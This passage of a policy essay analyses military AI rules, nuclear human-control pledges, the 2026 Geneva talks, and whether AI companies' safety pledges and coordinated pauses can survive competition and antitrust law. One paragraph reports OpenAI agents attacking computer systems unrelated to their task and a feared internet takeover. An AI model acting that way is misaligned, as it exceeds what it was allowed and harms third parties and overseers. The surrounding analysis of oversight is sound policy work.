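In the memorandum, Trump complained that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with bureaucracy while competitors deployed autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He named no country or weapon, and used the point to justify faster adoption in general. The memorandum still matters for the timing test, because it will show that the decision to revise the rules came first if the Pentagon later loosens the directive and blames something a rival did after June 2026.

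Trump's instructions suggest that the rules will become looser, but they do not settle the matter. The update must fit a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and of buying AI that is reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon would meet that definition if an operator could watch it and stop it, even if no one approved its targets beforehand. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", though commanders remain accountable for obeying the law. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict government use of their AI. Nguyen and Horowitz, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, link this rule to the dispute with Anthropic.

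The 90-day period ended in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December. People outside the government do not yet know what will change, or whether the Pentagon will blame a rival in the new text. Congress should be told even if the public is not, because a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to report and explain any change to the directive within 30 days. Later laws require annual reports on autonomous weapons until the end of 2029 and notice of any waiver.

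Hegseth has meanwhile made it riskier for officials to say no. In a 5 November memo on counter-drone weapons, he wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". The memo did not revise Directive 3000.09, but the argument from speed is strongest for defence against drones.

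The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, an internal memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. If it does, it could give the armed forces a permanent interest in loose rules on autonomous weapons, just as the Royal Air Force had an interest in bombing between the wars.

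### Human judgment in law

A defence secretary can rewrite a directive alone but needs Congress to change a law. On 10 June 2026, days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on AI and autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the rules mostly follow a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

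The draft repeats the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but is more detailed. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it failed. The military would keep records of how each system chose its targets, and a central file of failures and near misses. The draft would also write the senior review into law.

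None of this would forbid autonomous weapons. The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of them and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would rely on the Pentagon's testing office to check the weapons, though the administration had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. One critic, quoted by Oyer and O'Shaughnessy (2026), warned that the provision might preserve "the appearance of human control" while its substance eroded.

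*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the House committee's version would address target selection by extending Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. This would fill a gap, because an AI system that proposes targets for human crews is not an autonomous weapon if a person still fires. According to NOTUS, in the war with Iran the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its records listed as a military site, reportedly because the data were out of date. A rule about who fires the weapon would not have prevented that strike.

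Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS he was not very worried about another update because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He still thought a law requiring human decisions about force could be useful. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said any discussion of policy had to include what adversaries were doing. Congress had not settled the matter by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress was still urging it, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put safeguards in the act.

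### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States also tried to spread its approach abroad. The State Department issued its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later, by the Congressional Research Service's count. They include Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China or Russia.

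The endorsers agree to review new systems for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't ban any weapons. The draft that the United States presented in The Hague in February 2023 included a statement on human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version left it out.

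Allied governments use similar language in their policies. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO. The word "appropriate" makes these standards easy to accept and very hard to break openly. A government that wants to give its weapons more freedom can reinterpret the standard by deciding that less human involvement has become appropriate. It might do so in a classified review that rivals and voters would not see.

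### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have made more definite pledges about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control and involvement in every action critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain also promised in its defence AI policy that year to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times.

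In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise. China partly did so on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia does not appear to have made a comparable promise.

The differences in wording between these promises could matter in a crisis. Suppose an AI system combines radar and satellite data, reports that 200 missiles are on their way, and leaves a president six minutes to decide. The president still decides, so the Lima statement is satisfied. The 2022 promise would also require people to stay involved in producing the warning, because the warning informs the decision. The Senate committee's draft is closer to the Lima wording. It would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten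 Gillibrand also wanted to ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the draft would not do so.

Leaders give up little by making this promise, since no president wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its own, and that should help the promise last. But automation has some military value when warning times are short or an attack might kill the leadership. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that case in the 1980s, though it kept a crew in a bunker to make the final decision. In 2019 two American specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider an AI-based system of its own. No government can check from outside whether another has automated part of its chain of command, so a breach would probably stay secret until something went wrong.

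The American pledge has already become weaker on paper. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued rules alongside its memorandum NSM-25 that banned agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 cancelled NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which on a natural reading includes that ban. The new memorandum has no public provision on nuclear weapons, although it calls for a new governance policy and a classified annex. As far as outsiders can tell, the 2022 statement has not been withdrawn, and Congress declared in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out nuclear orders. The United States has therefore not reversed its pledge, but it dropped the most specific rule for enforcing it and gave no reason.

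### China, Russia and the talks in Geneva

China has come closest among the major powers to renouncing autonomous weapons, though it still falls well short. In April 2018 its delegates told a UN meeting in Geneva that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but they did not propose a ban on developing them. In a paper that month, China described these weapons as lethal, free of human involvement from start to finish, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate in their attacks, and able to learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations.

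Hardly any army would want a weapon with all of these features. If a weapon must have all of them to fall under the ban, adding an off switch would make it legal. China could then build and use drones that choose their own targets without departing from its position. In 2022 it proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, which again left most useful designs permitted.

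Russia has promised less. It argues that existing international law is sufficient, and in December 2023 it voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, on which China abstained. The United States has also opposed a ban. It argued in 2018 that automated targeting could strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. This argument is serious, but landmines show its limits, because a weapon that is precise in tests can be indiscriminate where soldiers use it. American officials have also said that competitors might compel the United States to build autonomous weapons. Rivals' use would then be the reason for building them, but the United States has never formally promised not to.

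These governments all belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments banned blinding lasers in 1995. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2019 they agreed on non-binding principles, including that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Forty-two members told the group in September 2025 that its draft text was ready to serve as a basis for negotiations.

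Governments met again in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and finished after four in the morning on 21 November. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the outcome as a pledge to hold further talks and develop new rules within two years. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement did not settle whether the rules would be binding. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and diplomats spent the last night arguing over a few words.

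The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted binding rules called it "disappointing but could have been much worse". Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said delay put civilians at risk.

The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a text. Some observers and former officers therefore want to negotiate elsewhere, as Canada did with landmines in the 1990s. That would probably produce a stricter treaty sooner, but without the countries that make most of the weapons. Staying in Geneva keeps those countries in the talks but lets them weaken the rules. Even the subject of the talks is in dispute. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people do not agree on what "autonomous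 weapons" means.

### Which promises could governments reverse?

A government can reverse a pledge only if the pledge ruled something out. Most of the texts on military AI rule out nothing or constrain only procedures.

| Statement | What it rules out | What a reversal would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Work's speech, 2016 | Delegating lethal decisions to machines, except where people are too slow | Hard to identify, because it never became written policy |
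| Directive 3000.09 | Fielding an autonomous weapon without tests, senior approval (or a waiver) and "appropriate" human judgment | Dropping the review or the requirement, but not building the weapon |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No weapon | Withdrawing an endorsement, which would free a government to do very little |
| American, British and French statement, 2022 | Removing people from actions critical to nuclear use | Openly automating one of those actions |
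| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Letting a machine decide on nuclear use | Openly letting one decide |
| China's position, 2018 | Using, but not developing, weapons that nobody could stop | Using such a weapon and admitting it |
| Geneva decision, 2026 | Nothing yet | None until there are rules |

The two nuclear statements are the only clear pledges of restraint in this section made by several governments. Neither is a treaty, has an exit clause, or depends on what a rival does. A government could drop them without notice, but it would have to admit that it meant to let machines take part in starting a nuclear war, and that embarrassment may protect the pledges better than legal wording would.

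Directive 3000.09 and Germany's 2018 coalition agreement on armed drones both promised a process before a decision, without ruling out the weapon. The process still has some value because it takes time, creates a record and gives several officials a chance to object. The update to the directive will reverse a promise about procedure if it abolishes the senior review, but not if it merely lets officials approve weapons faster.

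Work's statement is the most likely to cause confusion. Because soldiers, journalists and some Pentagon officials believe that the United States bans weapons without a human in the loop, a future defence secretary could announce the end of the "ban" and blame China. The announcement would look like the reversals of 1917 and 1941, although there was never a written ban. The United States could also field such a weapon tomorrow, after a classified review, without breaking any pledge.

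## What the pattern predicts for AI pledges

The history of weapons pledges supports an argument about AI pledges with three premises:

1. Pledges of restraint tend to fail when the capability is valuable and a rival has it or seems about to get it.
2. AI capabilities are valuable, and rivals are pursuing them.
3. AI pledges mostly lack what made other pledges last, namely a clear line, compliance that outsiders can see, and a credible penalty.

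If all three are true, companies and governments will weaken their AI pledges when keeping them becomes a disadvantage, and will name a rival as the reason. The second prediction is easier to satisfy, because there is nearly always a rival to name, and governments have blamed one whether or not its conduct caused the reversal.

The argument applies much more to pledges that require a company or government to give up a lot than to pledges that require little, regardless of how valuable AI is in general. Armies gave up little when they accepted the ban on blinding lasers, and a president gives up little by promising that people will decide on nuclear launches. But a company that promises to stop training stronger models gives up the main thing AI companies compete on.

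### Objections to the premises

Commercial rivalry can wear down a pledge without a war, though many of the failures behind the first premise happened in wars, when governments feared defeat. Pledges made since 1945 have also failed much less often than earlier ones, which might suggest that peacetime AI pledges will last. But an AI company that falls behind still loses customers, staff and investors, which is bad, though different from losing a war. The American limits on drone exports are therefore a better comparison than Ypres. No one was attacking the United States, and it was losing only sales and influence to China, yet it reinterpreted the limits twice in five years. Commercial rivalry is also constant, whereas a weapon that a government renounces in peacetime may have no use for decades.

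A harder objection is that one government can bind several competitors. No authority stood above Germany and Britain in 1915, but Congress could impose the same limit on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI on the same day, and courts could punish any company that ignored it. The third premise would then be false for all five. For now this is only a possibility. President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation in September 2026, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The Pentagon has also pressed a company to drop a limit, and American law cannot bind a developer in China.

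The expected rival may also never appear. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it expected careless competitors to overtake it, but less than seven months later the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz. A mistaken expectation can still end a pledge, so this objection does not make AI pledges safer. But it does suggest that they would be safer if rivals could see what the others were doing.

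Amodei proposed something like this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Each leading company would give outside specialists the same access as employees, so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. He calls this the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares these "embedded evaluators" to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would match it (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026).

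Finally, kept AI pledges attract as little notice as kept weapons pledges. Google's promise on weapons, OpenAI's ban on military use and Anthropic's promise to pause are well known partly because they ended. Few people would have heard of Anthropic's contract limits on surveillance if the Pentagon had accepted them. A fair test of the argument requires listing the pledges before anyone knows how they turn out.

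### Is AI enough like a weapon?

Specialists disagree about how much of arms control history applies to AI. Scharre and Lamberth report the sceptics' view that AI is much harder to control than mines or missiles because it is a general-purpose technology developed by civilians. Both accept that a ban on all military uses is probably infeasible, but think governments could limit particular ones. They add that writing rules for a technology is difficult before anyone knows how it will develop. The delegates who discussed balloons in 1899 had the same problem, and they solved it by limiting their promise to a short period.

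The main argument for the comparison is that the incentives are alike. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), an article on antitrust law, describes AI development as a collective action problem. It cites the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, asked AI companies to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no company paused. That outcome is weaker evidence of a collective action problem than it looks, because some companies may have thought a pause useless. Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong.

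Unlike gas, an AI system can harm the company that builds it, which should make restraint easier. Amodei was alarmed when a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

In the model of two rival states, breaking a limit gained a state one point whatever its rival did (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). If building the system also exposes the builder to a risk of accidents that lowers its score by *c* points, each side does better by holding back when *c* is more than 1. But if each of two companies puts its own *c* at 0.5 and its competitor's at 1.5, both will build, and each will wish the other had stopped. Felstead makes a similar point, that every company may think itself more careful than the rest and conclude that it should keep going.

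### Predictions that could fail

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 fits the argument very well, but that case also helped to suggest the predictions, so it can't confirm them. The pledges to watch are those that had cost their makers little by December 2026. They include:

- the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI to embedded evaluators
- Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a much stronger model to help build the next one
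- the promises by several governments to keep people in control of nuclear weapons
- the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a single page that asks for four layers of checks, including reviews by outside evaluators and independent supervision by the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

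| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The maker weakens a pledge before it first has to give something up | A company narrows its evaluators' access before they have delayed any release | The company keeps the same terms after they cost it a release date or a big customer |
| The maker keeps the words but narrows their meaning | "Evaluator" or "human control" comes to cover less than it did | The definitions stay the same, or get stricter, as models approach the limit |
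| A conditional promise replaces a flat one | New wording makes the promise depend on what other developers do | The company keeps a flat promise after a rival openly refuses to make it |
| The maker names a rival | The explanation cites competitors or China | The explanation cites only other reasons, such as cost or a flaw in the rule |
| Once a law binds all American companies, the rival they name is foreign | Companies ask for relief from the law because of China | Companies accept the law, or complain only about one another |

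The evidence on the first prediction is already mixed. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nine months later it announced that it had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. But in 2025 it introduced costly safeguards while still unsure that its models required them, and in 2026 it kept its contract limits when the Pentagon punished it for them.

The record on definitions is also mixed. Before version 3.0, Anthropic's scaling policy had two thresholds for AI that does research. The lower one was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. As GovAI explains, reaching it committed the company to making a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold and dropped the commitment. GovAI also explains that if crossing a threshold means expensive safeguards or a pause, a company has an incentive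 not to admit that it has crossed. Anthropic did admit it in November, but by then crossing the threshold no longer obliged it to pause, so the admission had much smaller consequences.

A conditional promise can start from a strict standard or a lax one. GovAI notes that Anthropic's conditions used to set out when it could lower strong safeguards, and now set out when it should raise weaker ones. A company that is unsure about its rivals therefore keeps strong safeguards under the old arrangement and weak ones under the new. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is a good test of the argument because Anthropic made it without conditions. If Anthropic kept the commitment for several years while a major competitor refused to do the same, that would count against the argument.

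The argument would be wrong if, by the end of 2028, most of the listed pledges were intact and their makers had given something up to keep them. One exception would not refute it, because it claims only a tendency. If the makers had given up nothing, intact pledges would be little evidence either way, since no one would have had a reason to break them.

### What the state laws enforce

A law that applied to every competitor could stop a careless company from gaining on a careful one. California, New York and Illinois have each written some of the companies' voluntary practices into law. According to GovAI, safety frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for the California and New York acts.

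California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, send the state regular reports on catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

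These laws make it easier to see whether a company keeps its promises, but they let the company decide what to promise. None of the duties above sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop. Under SB 53, a developer may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and Anthropic published the new text and an explanation that day. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so California may not be able to enforce the better-known scaling policy. An audit has a similar limit if the auditor checks a company only against its own framework, because a company that promises little can easily pass.

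The penalties are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and a developer at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue earns that much in less than 18 hours. In the model of two rivals, a fine, like the risk of accidents, changes a rival's choice only if it exceeds the gain from breaking the limit. The laws still remove one advantage of secrecy, because a company that would prefer to hide its incidents has to report them just as its rivals do.

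In June 2026 Amodei argued that such laws were no longer enough. He wrote that Anthropic had supported transparency rules because nothing more had seemed possible. He now wanted mandatory testing, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the release of models that fail "should be blocked or reversed". That month OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework, in the same week as a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). In November Amodei listed five principles for a federal law, including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. The September accord refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting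 responsibility".

### Agreement among companies

Without a federal law, the companies could agree on a limit among themselves. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Anthropic had already written that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which was in effect both a conditional pledge and an invitation for rivals to join.

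American antitrust law makes the invitation risky, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal without hearing any justification. Felstead argues that a court might see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not count safety among them. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

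*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out four ways to stop work on models that fail tests for dangerous abilities. Felstead assesses the legal risk of each:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Does it remove a rival's advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement | No |
| Companies agree to pause under set conditions | High | Yes, among those that join and comply |
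| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work | Yes, among those that sign |
| The law requires the tests and the pauses | Hardly any | Yes, for every company the law reaches |

A pause among companies holds better if it has clear triggers, a duty to notify the others, inspection, and consequences for cheating. These features also create the companies' legal problem because, as Felstead points out, they would prove to a court that an agreement existed. Governments never had this problem when they limited naval tonnage or nuclear tests, because no higher law prohibited them from agreeing to such limits.

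The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's September essay, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now includes xAI, in federal court in California on 18 September. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) lists the events they rely on. Amodei wrote on 12 September that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow waiver from the government. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint cites no internal documents and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It does not allege that the companies invented their worries about safety.

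The plaintiffs are seeking an injunction and triple damages. If a court found, for example, that a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers 5 per cent of a $240 annual subscription, the damages would be $120 million, or $360 million when tripled. A company could then owe far more for agreeing to slow down than New York could fine it for a first breach of its safety duties.

The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, so by their own argument Anthropic's delay in November was lawful. American courts have long held that competitors who copy one another without agreeing do not break section 1. Each company could therefore pause, watch the others and resume if they did not follow. To establish an agreement, the plaintiffs treat public statements as an offer and an acceptance. If this argument succeeds, companies will have good reason not to disclose what would make them slow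 down, and rivals will find their restraint harder to recognise.

### An exemption, guidance or a statute

Critics distrust the request for antitrust relief because of who is asking. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption bid a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", an attempt to keep new competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes a request for a broad exemption, while Amodei's essay asked only for a narrow waiver. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow.

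These critics have a point even if the companies are sincere. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without "sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that lets every company keep its position also protects the leader's. Governments have used arms control to lock in an advantage too, though the limits could still be useful. But a company that fell behind because of such a limit would have an obvious reason to break it.

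Official guidance would be a smaller step. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. Most of the antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Guidance would only partly reassure company lawyers, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and it would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

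Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress ordered developers to stop at defined thresholds, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. In June, he saw no sign that such a law was coming soon. A statute would also provide the clear line and the penalty that voluntary pledges lack, at least for American companies.

It would not bind Chinese developers, which is one of Amodei's main reasons for rejecting a complete pause. He wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting incidents. This could help each government recognise when an incident was an accident, as a message between commanders did at Anzio. But both armies at Anzio were already observing a limit on gas, and the United States and China have not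 agreed on a comparable limit on how fast they develop AI.
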